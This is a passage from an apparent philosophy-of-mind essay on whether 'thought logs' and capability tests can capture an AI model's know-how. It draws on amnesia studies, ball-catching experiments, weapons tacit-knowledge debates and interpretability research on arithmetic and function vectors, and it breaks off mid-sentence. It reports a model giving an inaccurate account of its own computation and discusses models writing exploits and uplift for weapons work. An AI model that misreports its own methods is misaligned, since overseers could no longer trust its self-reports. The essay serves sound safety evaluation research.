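The first formula means that I know somebody murdered b. A detective may know this on arriving at the scene. The second means that there is a particular person whom I know to be the murderer. Hintikka added that the detective must also know who that person is. "The first speaker" is a true answer to "Who gave the first speech?", but the questioner learns nothing from it.

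The same contrast applies to plans. If σ stands for a plan, K∃σ Works(σ) means that I know some plan works, and ∃σ K Works(σ) means that there is a particular plan I know to work. Anyone who trusts a security bulletin may know that some exploit works against a server without knowing which one. A person who has written and tested an exploit knows of a particular one that works.

Wang (2015), in *A Logic of Knowing How*, gives an exact condition for knowing how to achieve a goal φ in circumstances ψ, written Kh(ψ, φ). There must be a single sequence of actions that the agent can carry out from every situation where ψ holds, without ever getting stuck, and that always ends with φ true. In symbols, where s and t are situations:

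Kh(ψ, φ) ⇔ ∃σ ∀s [ψ holds at s → (σ is strongly executable at s ∧ ∀t (σ can lead from s to t → φ holds at t))]

A sequence of actions is "strongly executable" if the next action is always possible, however the earlier ones turn out. The situations and actions form a map of what the agent knows about its own abilities. The formula contains no K. Wang draws on both sides of the philosophical debate.

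One of Wang's examples is a doctor whose patient has a symptom with two possible causes. Treatment *a* followed by *b* cures the patient if the first cause is present, and *b* followed by *a* if the second is. The wrong order may be fatal. Each cause has a sequence that works (∀s∃σ is true), but no single sequence works for both (∃σ∀s is false). So the doctor does not know how to cure the patient given only the symptom, but does know how given both the symptom and the cause.

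Stating the circumstances explicitly resolves the case of the cook who has run out of sugar, because the cook still knows how to bake a cake given the ingredients. It would also improve reports of capability tests, since "the model can write this exploit" means little unless the report states what tools, access and information the model had.

As a definition of dangerous ability, though, the condition is too strict in requiring guaranteed success. Wang leaves probability for later work. An exploit that works one time in three would not meet the condition, but it could still be dangerous because an attacker, unlike the doctor, can often try again.

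In another respect, Wang's condition is too weak, because it requires only that a successful plan exist on the map. Someone who knows what every turn of a Rubik's cube does has a complete map of the puzzle. Some sequence of turns solves any given scramble, so by Wang's condition this person knows how to solve it. Most people in that position cannot, for the same reason that Bob failed at his puzzle about fractions. The logic also implies that an agent who knows how to get from p to r, and from r to q, knows how to get from p to q. A log could therefore list two harmless-looking steps that together amount to a break-in, without showing whether the model would ever combine them.

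### Less demanding kinds of belief and knowledge

People who catch a ball flick their gaze ahead of it, but they believe that they watch it the whole time. They know how to catch but would deny a correct description of how they do it. Intellectualists can still credit them with the right belief by adopting Robert Stalnaker's account of belief. On that account, a person believes something if they are disposed to act in ways that would generally satisfy their desires, whatever those are, if that belief and their other beliefs were true. A player who consistently catches balls by a certain method therefore believes that the method works, even if she could never describe it.

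This saves intellectualism by making belief much more like skill. A log based on it would have entries for many skills, but its compiler would have to write them after watching the model perform, as with Dennett's remark about the queen. But a belief in this sense has to serve whatever the person wants at the time, and some habits don't. Susie taps on the packet whenever she smokes, whatever she wants from Joe, so her tapping isn't evidence that she believes it annoys him. A tester could similarly check whether a model's persuasive phrasing appears only when the model has a reason to persuade. If it appears all the time, even a log this inclusive may have no entry for it.

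John Bengson and Marc Moffett take another position between the two camps. Swimming motions are a way of escaping an avalanche, but a swimmer from the tropics who has never heard of snow does not know how to escape one. They conclude that know-how requires familiarity with a way of doing something and a correct conception of that way. A model might have a skill without connecting it to a dangerous use, and the skill would then appear in its log in harmless terms.

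Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Davies wanted something between a rule that a system stores explicitly and a rule that merely fits its behaviour. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might fit the rule that cats have pointy ears, and fit equally well the rule that they have slit pupils. W. V. Quine had raised this problem against Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the rules of their grammar. Davies set three conditions:

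- *Semantic description.* The system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
- *Causal systematicity.* Where several pairs of inputs and outputs follow one pattern of meaning, a single component inside the system is responsible for all of them.
- *Syntactic structure.* The inputs that belong together share some property that brings this component into play.

A network that completes sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" may have one component that handles all such sentences, or it may have memorised each sentence separately. The outputs could be identical, but an experimenter can tell the two apart by changing parts of the network. Changing the shared component changes every answer about the tower, while changing one memorised item changes only one answer.

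Davies himself thought that neural networks fail the third condition because the word "coffee" produces different activations in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there is no shared property to trigger a shared component. Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Language models turn words with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, and she argues that this similarity is enough to send them through the same processing.

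Her main evidence comes from experiments in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights of the language model GPT-J to change a single fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The model then usually gave the new answer to reworded questions, while most unrelated answers stayed the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits did not always carry over, and a later team found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether the method had located the fact. Chalmers also points out that after an edit that moved the tower to Rome, the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

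These experiments concern a fact, and a skill might be organised differently. If one component recognised mishandled inputs in many programs, a log could include the rule it applies, even if the model could not state that rule. But Budding allows that some structures that guide behaviour may have no description in meaningful terms, even in principle. A system can also be skilled without meeting Davies's conditions. For example, a chess endgame table plays perfectly but has no shared component, because it stores every position separately.

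### Knowing facts as a skill

In *Knowing That as Knowing How*, Piccinini and Hetherington reverse intellectualism. They hold that knowing a fact consists of knowing how to do several things and exercising that know-how. The knower must be able to represent the fact, base the representation on the fact, use the representation to guide action and store traces of it. For example, someone who knows that the door is locked can form that representation by trying the handle and use it later by fetching the key.

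They support this with evidence from neuroscience that brains build models of the body and its surroundings and use them to control behaviour. They add that sentences describe these models badly. A brain's representation of a falling ball is closer to "such a thing is there now and will probably move like this" than to "the ball is there", and it does not combine with "not" and "or" as a sentence does. They call a representation implicit if its owner cannot put it into language, or can do so only with a lot of computation. On this definition, some of what a log leaves out may be possible to put into language, given enough computation.

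Their account covers only the basic knowledge of surroundings that most animals have, and they leave scientific and mathematical knowledge for later. Applying it to a language model, which learns much of what it knows from text, would take further argument. If the account does apply, every factual entry in a log stands for a set of abilities, and a tester should check that the model can use a fact before concluding that the model knows it.

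In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017) also write that knowledge depends on skill. For example, a baseball outfielder knows where the ball will land through skill at fielding. This is a weaker claim than Piccinini and Hetherington's, because skill can produce knowledge without being what knowledge consists of. But it fits Chalmers's chess log, where the player's skill produces the judgment about the queen.

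### More than one correct log

All these predictions assume that there is one correct log. Chalmers's chess player has the goal of winning and judges that moving the queen to f8 will win. The move would make just as much sense if the player had the goal of losing and judged that moving the queen to f8 would lose. Later moves may not show which description is correct, because an interpreter can keep reversing the goal and the judgments together.

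*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* takes this problem from Quine and Donald Davidson. It is most serious for interpretivists, who hold that a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation of it assigns. According to the abstract, defenders of thought logging must either give up interpretivism or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

Evidence from inside the network may help settle what its states represent. Chalmers accepts that theories based only on how a system uses its states often leave their content unsettled, and he notes that theorists increasingly combine use with information, meaning what a state correlates with. If a pattern of activations appears only in positions that are winning for the player, that counts against reading it as a judgment that the player will lose. Davies's method of interfering with components can also rule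 out some interpretations. Such evidence is less useful on Stalnaker's account, because he defines belief by dispositions to act.

The problem is worse for reading goals than for measuring ability. An observer can count how many games the player wins without deciding whether it wanted to win them. Similarly, if a model breaks into a server, the server is compromised whether or not the model wanted to break in.

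### Predictions for logs and tests

A log of only active attitudes would, on all of these views, omit knowledge the model isn't using, so the table assumes a log that also covers stored attitudes. That log could still omit a skill, either because the model has no attitude about how to do the task or because no sentence conveys the attitude it has.

| View | What a complete log would contain | How it could still miss a skill | What a capability test should look like |
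|---|---|---|---|
| Ryle's anti-intellectualism | The facts the model knows, plus any skills that observers have added as dispositions | There may be no attitude to record | Many varied attempts at the task, scored by rate of success |
| Intellectualism with practical modes | "This is a way for me to do it", held in a practical way | The same sentence fits a model that has the skill and one that lacks it | Performance of the task, since correct answers about it are not enough |
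| Pavese's program model | A program, with a list of operations the model can already perform | The basic operations have no knowledge of facts behind them | Checks of the basic operations, then of the whole task |
| Wang's logic of knowing how | A map of actions and their results | A plan may exist on the map that the model never finds | Attempts from many starting points, with tools and access stated |
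| Stalnaker's undemanding belief | Every belief that fits the model's dispositions to act | Habits that operate whatever the model wants, like Susie's, have no entry | Performance under different goals, before anyone writes the log |
| Davies's tacit knowledge | Rules that match shared components in the network | A component may have no description, or the model may have memorised each case | Performance on related tasks before and after changing a component |
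| Knowing facts as a skill | Facts, each standing for abilities to represent and use it | Some representations are too costly or impossible to put into sentences | Tasks that require the model to use each fact, not just state it |
| Underdetermined attitudes | Several incompatible lists that fit equally well | What is missing depends on the interpreter's choices | Counts of outcomes that don't depend on the model's goals |

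## Evidence from people: amnesia, expert self-report and weapons work

If knowing how to do something consists of knowing facts, a person who can't retain new facts shouldn't be able to retain a new skill. Psychologists could test this after 1953, when a surgeon removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat a 27-year-old man's severe epilepsy. The man, whom researchers called H.M., had far fewer seizures afterwards, but he could form almost no new memories of facts or events.

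His intelligence survived, but his memory did not recover. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) report in *Further analysis of the hippocampal amnesic syndrome* that he scored 118 on an IQ test in 1962 but only 64 on the matching memory scale, which is far below normal. He later had a job mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays, but after working there on weekdays for six months he could not describe what he did. He once remarked that "every day is alone in itself," and during a hospital stay he rang for the night nurse on three nights to ask where he was.

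### What H.M. could still learn

In 1962 Brenda Milner reported an experiment in which H.M. had to draw a line between the two outlines of a star while seeing the star and his hand only in a mirror. *Unwrapping the mirror tracing task* explains that this is hard at first because the mirror requires movements that conflict with well-learned habits. He did 30 trials over three days, according to AtlanticOER's *Introduction to Memory*. Psychology Wizard's *Scoville & Milner (1957)*, a page for students, gives error counts that are best treated as approximate. H.M. made about 30 errors on his first attempt and 10 by his seventh. On the second day he started with 25 errors and was soon making fewer than 10, and by the third day he made fewer than 5 each time. He did not remember having seen the task before.

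Milner gave no figures for healthy people. *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* (Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues, 1993) later found that amnesic patients learned mirror tracing as well as healthy volunteers and could transfer the skill to a different pattern. H.M. still had the skill after a gap of nearly a year.

In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire extended the finding to reading mirror-reversed words, a skill that involves no drawing. With practice, their amnesic patients improved as fast as healthy people, and they kept the skill for at least three months. Cohen and Squire used Ryle's terms in their title, calling the result a "dissociation of knowing how and knowing that". Psychologists came to distinguish declarative memory, which a person can state, from procedural memory, which shows in performance.

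Critics of intellectualism turned these results into an argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in four steps:

1. The brain's procedural system is distinct from its declarative system.
2. The procedural system stores the whole of a person's know-how for movements.
3. The declarative system stores all knowledge of facts.
4. So some know-how does not require knowledge of facts.

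H.M.'s case alone is weak support for the first premise. A star-tracing habit may be easier to keep than a fact, so damage to a single memory system could erase the fact first. Researchers therefore looked for patients with the opposite pattern, and Shumita Roy and Norman Park used unusual tools to find them.

The tools were built from a children's construction toy, and each had its own purpose. Roy and Park (2018) point out in *Response* that people who had not seen a demonstration could neither use the tools properly nor say what they were for. *Effects of dividing attention on memory for declarative and procedural aspects* (Roy and Park, 2016) summarises how patients did when they trained with the tools. D.A., a man with amnesia, improved with practice at a normal rate but remembered very little about what the tools were like or how to hold them. People with Parkinson's disease, which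 damages a region important for procedural memory, remembered those things well and could carry out the parts of each task accurately, but three weeks later they had lost the speed they had gained. It is hard to explain both patterns by saying that one kind of memory is easier than the other.

Neither group could use the tools skilfully on request. D.A. could not show what to do with a tool he had practised with, but he improved remarkably once the experimenter put the object it worked on in its starting place. Roy and Park then trained 32 healthy adults, giving them a second task during part of the training. The second task harmed their grip, their later accuracy with the tools and their memory of them, but they still got faster at the normal rate. Using an unfamiliar tool seems to draw on both kinds of memory, which is a problem for the second premise.

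### The reply that H.M. needed instructions

Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, reject the second premise. They point out that H.M. received spoken instructions each time he did the task and used this knowledge while he still had it. Later amnesic patients, including D.A., also needed fresh instructions every day. A tennis player who had to be told repeatedly during a match what a racket is would play badly.

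On their account, H.M. kept "motor acuity", meaning movements that are smoother and vary less. They compare it to how people get better with practice at judging whether lines are tilted. A skill such as tennis combines acuity with growing knowledge of what to do and when, so H.M. never acquired a whole skill. In the 1960s, Suzanne Corkin had seen one part improve without the other in a single task. When H.M. traced a maze by touch, he got faster with practice but made just as many errors.

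A larger study supports their reading more than its main result suggests. In *The scope of preserved procedural memory in amnesia*, Cavaco, Anderson and colleagues (2004) taught ten amnesic patients and 25 healthy people five new tasks, including weaving on a loom in a repeating five-step routine and pouring water into narrow cylinders from 20 centimetres above. The patients improved about as steeply as the healthy group and kept the skills for two months or more. But the team had chosen tasks with an obvious goal and method, and an experimenter corrected any missteps at the loom. So people with amnesia can learn and keep many kinds of practised movement, at least when the plan is obvious from the task or another person supplies it.

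Stanley and Krakauer explain how H.M. was able to start the task. They attribute his improvement to acuity rather than to the instructions, which were the same on the third day as on the first. They agree that acuity is not knowledge of facts, so both sides accept that something other than knowledge of facts reduced his errors from 30 to fewer than 5. They disagree about whether to call it a skill.

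How H.M. improved is less clear than either side's account implies. When people's movements miss their target, the brain adjusts later movements without their noticing. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* (2021) cites evidence that this adjustment makes performance worse in mirror tasks, even after a few days of practice, and raises the question of how H.M. could have succeeded without deliberate strategies. If the adjustment hindered him, calling his improvement "acuity" doesn't explain how it happened.

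A thought log of H.M. at the drawing table would have had much the same entries on both days: the goal of staying between the lines, the instructions, and the belief that he had never done this before. A reader could not have learned from it that he made only a fraction of the errors on the later day. Chalmers's wider category of attitudes might help, since a changed mapping from what H.M. saw to how he moved could count as an attitude, but whoever compiled the log would have to find that mapping in his brain.

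### The repaired argument

The argument's defenders can replace its second premise with a weaker one, that there is more to know-how than declarative knowledge. They can still conclude that know-how includes something besides knowledge of facts. Stanley and Krakauer seem to accept this, since they write that there is more to skill than knowledge.

Other intellectualists disagree. Cath replies that procedural representations may be a prerequisite for know-how without being part of it, just as people need working eyes to learn the colour of a desk but their eyes are not part of what they know. Pavese gives the same reply here as she gives to Fridland, that procedural representations are practical ones and so part of know-how. Someone testing for dangerous abilities doesn't need to settle Cath's distinction, because a model that lacks a prerequisite fails at the task just as surely as one that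 lacks part of the know-how.

The third premise is also open to attack. It equates knowledge of facts with what psychologists call declarative memory, the contents of which people can usually state. Stanley and Krakauer answer with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought it strange that someone could know the height of Mont Blanc but be unable to say it, but not strange that someone could know how a clarinet sounds and be unable to say that. They conclude that a person can know a fact without being able to put it into words.

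A later patient, L.S.J., raises a different doubt about the same premise. She was an artist, musician and amateur pilot who developed amnesia and forgot a great deal of general knowledge, including who had painted famous works. Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory* describes a study by Emma Gregory and colleagues, which found that she still knew facts related to making art, playing music, flying and driving. If facts about a skill can survive when other facts are lost, the declarative system may not store all facts in the same way. This is a single case, though, and she had practised these skills for years before her illness.

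This evidence gives little reason to expect that a language model stores facts and skills separately. Surgery and disease can damage one human memory system and spare another because the two depend on different tissue. A model's facts and skills share one set of weights, so only experiments on models can show whether a model can lose one and keep the other. A model's lack of memory between conversations also differs from H.M.'s amnesia. He retained a skill from practice sessions he had forgotten, whereas a model with fixed weights retains neither the facts nor the effects of practice.

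### What ball catchers say they do

Unlike amnesic patients, healthy experts remember learning their skills, but they can still be wrong about what they do. The best evidence comes from running forwards or backwards to catch a ball, a skill whose method researchers have worked out in detail.

The method depends on the angle α between the horizontal and the catcher's line of sight to the ball. Suppose that someone throws a ball from eye height straight at a catcher's eyes, and ignore air resistance. Let u be the ball's horizontal speed, T the length of the flight and g the acceleration due to gravity. At time t:

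height above the eyes = (g/2) · t · (T − t)

distance from the eyes = u · (T − t)

tan α = height ÷ distance = (g/2u) · t

The factor (T − t) cancels, so tan α grows at a constant rate, and α keeps rising, more and more slowly, until the catch, even while the ball is falling. The catcher's gaze rises and then drops if the ball is going to land short, and swings upwards faster and faster if it is going overhead. Catchers can therefore meet the ball without working out where it will land, just by running at a speed that keeps the angle rising at a slowing rate.

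In the first experiment in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill* (Reed, McLeod and Dienes, 2010), 18 people who considered themselves better than average at ball games explained how they would know which way to run to catch a ball. Only one, a physics student, mentioned the angle of gaze, and he was trying to work out the answer from first principles and got it wrong. Some of the others credited experience, and the rest said they watched for the top of the ball's flight. That cannot be right, because a catcher's gaze rises smoothly through that moment with nothing to mark it, and fielders set off in the right direction before the ball reaches its highest point.

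In the second experiment, the team gave 24 students a large hint by explaining the angle of gaze, then asked how it would change during five kinds of throw. The students did well on balls that landed short or went overhead, scoring up to 98% for accuracy. For a ball caught at eye level, the case that matters for catching, they scored 28%, and most thought their gaze would go up and then down. They were just as confident about this answer as about the others, and the better players among them scored no higher.

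The third experiment tested whether people know the answer while they are catching. Nine students caught balls while attending to their gaze, and straight after each throw they chose from seven descriptions of how it had moved. In video of each student's best eye-level catch, the gaze rose throughout. One student picked the right description, six said it had gone up and then stayed constant, and two said it had dropped sharply at the end. The six were not far off, since the rise does slow down. Still, Reed and colleagues point to earlier work in which catchers controlled this angle well beyond the range of these throws, which suggests that the visual system was registering the change. In this small group, the more skilled players were more confident but no more accurate.

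Better questions raised the average score for eye-level catches from 28%, when people imagined the throw and answered in their own words, to 53%, when they had just made a catch and chose from a list. The difference was on the edge of statistical significance. A tester who asks only once, and in the abstract, will underestimate what people can report.

Reed and colleagues picked gaze because anyone can tell whether they are looking up or down. David Shanks and Mark St. John, two sceptics about unconscious knowledge, had argued that people's failure to state the rules of grammar proves little, because the brain might hold those rules as connection weights, which nobody could be expected to report. That objection applies to most of what a language model has learned, though not to gaze. Experiments would have to show whether models describe their own methods any better than ball catchers do.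 The catchers are a harder case for a thought log than a missing entry, because an accurate record of their beliefs would contain a confidently stated method of catching that would make them miss the ball.

### What surgeons leave out

Surgeons can say much more about their work than ball catchers can, but they often don't. In 2010, Maura Sullivan and colleagues filmed three experts teaching an emergency operation to open a patient's airway. They compared each lesson with a full list of steps they had compiled from structured interviews with surgeons, and reported in 2014 that the experts had left out about half of the actions and more than 70% of the decisions. Prompting in an interview raised the share of all steps the experts described from 44% to about two thirds.

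The surgeons knew most of what they left out and could describe it. Actions that have become automatic are easy to skip, and an interviewer can recover some of them by asking "how did you decide that?" But the list of steps also came from surgeons' descriptions. If part of the skill is in the feel of the tissue and no surgeon can describe it, the list omits it too, and it can't be counted as missing. Three surgeons are also too few for the exact percentages to mean much.

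A language model learns from what people like these surgeons write down. One manual may omit most of the decisions, but a model trains on many manuals, forum arguments and accounts of failures, and different writers omit different things. The text will be least informative about steps that every expert leaves out or that nobody can describe.

### Weapons work

The same question has arisen about the most dangerous skills people have. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the design and production of nuclear weapons cannot be written down in full, so having the documents and materials is not enough to build one. They interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories, who described a kind of judgement that took years to acquire, mostly from older colleagues, and that computer simulations could not replace. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designing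 and testing stopped for long enough, the people with that judgement would retire and die, and the world might in part "uninvent" the bomb.

They also looked at countries that had help. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of an American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took about four years after 1945 to test its own. The delay suggests that tacit knowledge mattered but does not measure it, because Soviet engineers also had to find uranium and build reactors. An American experiment suggests that tacit knowledge matters less. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. They did not have to build it, so the experiment is better evidence about how much design judgement bright newcomers can reconstruct than about the skills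 of machinists and metallurgists.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case about biological weapons in a 2012 article and a 2014 book. She studied state programmes, including the Soviet and American ones, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried and failed to cause mass casualties with biological agents. She argues that materials and written procedures were not enough, because laboratory work depends on habits that people pick up from one another. Soviet staff who moved production to a new site still relied on experienced workers from older ones. She gives as much weight to organisation. Secrecy kept scientists from sharing what they knew, and poor management broke up teams before they could learn from their mistakes.

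Secrecy and bad management make this history hard to interpret, because a programme with those problems would probably have failed even if every step had been easy to write down. Documents were not enough for the groups that had them, but the cases do not show how much of the failure was due to a lack of skill.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue in a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND that safety assessments of AI models wrongly assume that biological weapons require skills nobody can put into words. They cite people without formal training who carried out difficult technical work, including the Norwegian extremist who made explosives for his 2011 attack. They also argue that models can already describe much of what a novice would need. The Norwegian example involves chemistry rather than living organisms, and one person's success doesn't show how many others tried and gave up.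 But it is enough to refute the claim that difficult technical work always requires an apprenticeship.

Other critics accept that the barrier was real but expect it to fall. Gautam Mukunda and colleagues noted in 2009 that synthetic biology aims to make genetic engineering cheaper, more reliable and accessible to more people. When a company sells a kit or service that replaces skilled laboratory work, the buyer no longer needs that skill. Historical evidence cannot settle how far this has gone, but trials that give laboratory novices AI help now test part of the question directly.

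The weapons cases are a better guide to dangerous laboratory skills than to exploit writing. A model that advises on laboratory work depends on a person to carry out its instructions, and that person may lack the unwritten skills needed to follow them. But a model can write an exploit itself, because an exploit is text. A computer can check immediately whether the exploit works, and the model can train on thousands of its own attempts, so it can learn things about breaking into programs that no expert ever wrote down.

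## How models carry out tasks internally, and whether they can say how

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, answers 95 when a user asks for 36 + 59. If the user then asks how it got the answer, it replies that it added 6 and 9, "carried the 1" and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the computation behind the answer and found that the model had used a different method.

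Like the ball catchers, the model does the task well but misdescribes how it does it. Unlike the catchers' description, the model's would work for a person who followed it. Researchers can also look directly at the model's computation and change parts of it, which nobody can do with a ball catcher.

### Adding 36 and 59

One part of the network estimates the sum. Features for "near 36" and "near 60" feed into a feature for "the sum is near 92". At the same time, another part works on the last digits, where a feature for "6 plus 9" feeds into one for "the sum ends in 5". The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model never carries a 1 from one column to the next.

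Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how the team found this. A language model has components called attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each word. The team considered the individual units of the MLPs too hard to read, because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. So they worked in five steps:

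1. They trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at once. The version for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They ran the model on one prompt with these features in place of the MLPs, keeping the attention heads' behaviour fixed and adding a correction for whatever the features failed to reproduce.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, which gave a graph of the computation.
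4. They removed the minor parts of the graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explains.
5. They labelled the remaining features by looking at what activates them. For addition they could try all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

A graph made this way describes the substitute network, and the original model might work differently. The team therefore tested the original by reversing the activity of chosen features. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that the same logic predicts, and Ameisen and colleagues caution against giving the exact digits much weight. Stronger evidence is that interfering with the last-digit path left the estimate of 92 mostly intact, and interfering with the estimate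 did not change the last digit.

The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in a table, and there is a mathematical reason why the network needs such entries. A feature becomes active when the contributions of its inputs add up to more than some threshold. Let f(x, y) be the total for x + y, measured from the threshold, so that the feature is active when f is positive. Then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

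because both sides contain the same four contributions. If a feature responds to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be too. A feature meant to detect "the sum is 5" would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network cannot recognise sums in one step, and it gets around this with features for particular pairs of digits. Like many people, it has memorised the addition table.

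The same table entry, a feature for "6 plus 9", is also active outside arithmetic problems. One example is a list of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. Another is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where counting 36 years from 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the team replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9" in the citation, the model predicted 1998.

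The team also traced the conversation in which the model said it had carried a 1, and found the same features as in the bare sum, which suggests that it didn't carry a 1 there either. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from training, because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by having its weights adjusted until the answers came out right. Nothing forced the explanation to match the method. This is one exchange about one sum, so it shows that such a mismatch can happen but not how often.

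### Addition on a dial

Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which got between 77% and 98% of the same 10,000 sums right. They found that all three represent a number *a* roughly as a point on a helix:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

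The brackets contain nine quantities. The first is the number itself, and the other eight give the positions of the hands on four dials, with two coordinates for each hand. The hands go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. The 2-unit dial shows whether the number is odd or even, and the 10-unit dial shows its last digit. C is a table of coefficients that converts the nine quantities into the model's activations.

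On such dials a model can add by turning the hands. If the hand on the dial of 10 moves 6 places and then 9 more, it stops at 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on very small networks, and describe four steps in GPT-J:

1. The model represents each of the two numbers as a helix at the place where the number appears.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the end of the prompt.
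3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 use this helix to raise the score of the correct answer.

To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the activations for that number with the helix for the right one and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activations. A standard statistical summary with the same number of terms raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09. The nine quantities that make up the helix therefore preserve most of what the model uses for addition. On three of five other tasks, including division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the statistical summary, so these models probably represent numbers with more than the helix.

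A 2024 paper by Nikankin and colleagues argued that models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than a definite algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues think that Haiku fits that description, while the Clock is a definite algorithm. The two accounts still overlap, because the dial of 10 carries the same information as Haiku's last-digit path, and the plain number in the helix could supply a rough size. The teams studied different models with different tools, so it is hard to know whether the remaining disagreement comes from the models or the tools. The disagreement matters for a thought log. On Ameisen and colleagues' account, the log's compiler can write "the sum ends in 5" as an entry along the way. On the Clock account, the model turns several dials together, and a sentence about the last digit describes only one of them.

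### Activations that trigger a whole task

Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a language model continues with "small". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the place where a model represents which task it is doing:

1. They gave the model many prompts with examples of a task t, and recorded the average output of each attention head at the end of the prompt.
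2. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the model could no longer infer the task from them and did much worse.
3. They put the average output of a single head back in and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They repeated this for every head and many tasks.
4. They kept the heads with the largest effects (10 of the 448 in GPT-J) and added up their average outputs ā for the task:

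v_t = Σ ā_t, summed over the chosen heads

The result, v_t, is a list of numbers they call a function vector. They added it to the model's activations about a third of the way through the network while the model read a word with no examples. Without the vectors, GPT-J did what the task required 5.5% of the time, averaged over six tasks such as giving opposites, plurals and French translations. With them, it did so 57.5% of the time, and the larger Llama 2 went from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only words that the model gets right when given ten examples, so they measure how much of its existing ability the vector brings out.

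The vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completes "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x, but it did so 68% of the time after the team added the vector for opposites.

This looks more like starting a stored procedure than recalling a stored fact. The vector contains no list of opposites, and the same vector works for words that were not in the examples. It also can't produce opposites by a fixed shift in the activations, because if adding v turned "hot" into "cold" and adding v again turned "cold" back into "hot", then v + v would have to be zero. The rest of the network must do something different for each word. The vector has little effect when researchers add it in the late layers, which suggests that it triggers work in those layers. Todd and colleagues compare it to a function reference in programming, which lets one part of a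 program call a procedure written elsewhere.

The procedure may still consist of looking up facts. One of the six tasks was to name a country's capital. The vector selects that task, but the model must still retrieve the capital from facts stored somewhere in its weights.

Later work shows that the finding is not fully general. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors tend to work only when researchers take them from certain places in the prompt, such as the colon before an answer. In its tests on the Gemma 3 models, function vectors did not trigger a task when the prompt contained no examples. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes an alternative, the task vector, which researchers take directly from the activations without choosing any attention heads.

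### Know-how, tacit knowledge or neither

The feature for "6 plus 9" fits Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge well. Budding applied these conditions to language models. The feature's inputs and outputs have meanings, the model uses the same component for sums, tables and citations, and interfering with that component changes the answer as its meaning predicts. But through this feature the model tacitly knows a fact, that 6 plus 9 ends in 5.

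The rule for combining such facts is harder to find. No feature in the graph represents the rule "choose the number near 92 that ends in 5". The features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" each raise the scores of matching answers, and 95 scores highest. A log could list both judgments and still omit the step from them to 95. Lewis Carroll's pupil lacked that kind of step, and Cummins described it as a rule that a system executes without representing. Chalmers's proposed mechanism logging would help here, because the log's compiler could attach the circuit to a judgment the log would contain ("the sum is 95").

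On Pavese's view, the whole circuit is a program made of simpler operations, and so a practical way of representing how to add. A follower of Ryle could say that the researchers have explained an ability and found that only some of its parts are knowledge of facts. The tracing doesn't settle which view is right, but it shows which parts of the ability a reader could find in a list of facts and which are only in the connections, which is more useful for safety.

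A function vector is more like an intention than like either kind of knowledge. Someone who found the translation vector active would know that the model was about to translate a word, much as the chess player's log records the goal of winning. The vector wouldn't show them how good the translation would be.

### Asking models about changes inside them

Researchers can test whether a model's report about itself is true by causing the internal event themselves, so that they know the right answer. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one and what it was about, and added the difference to its activations while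 it answered.

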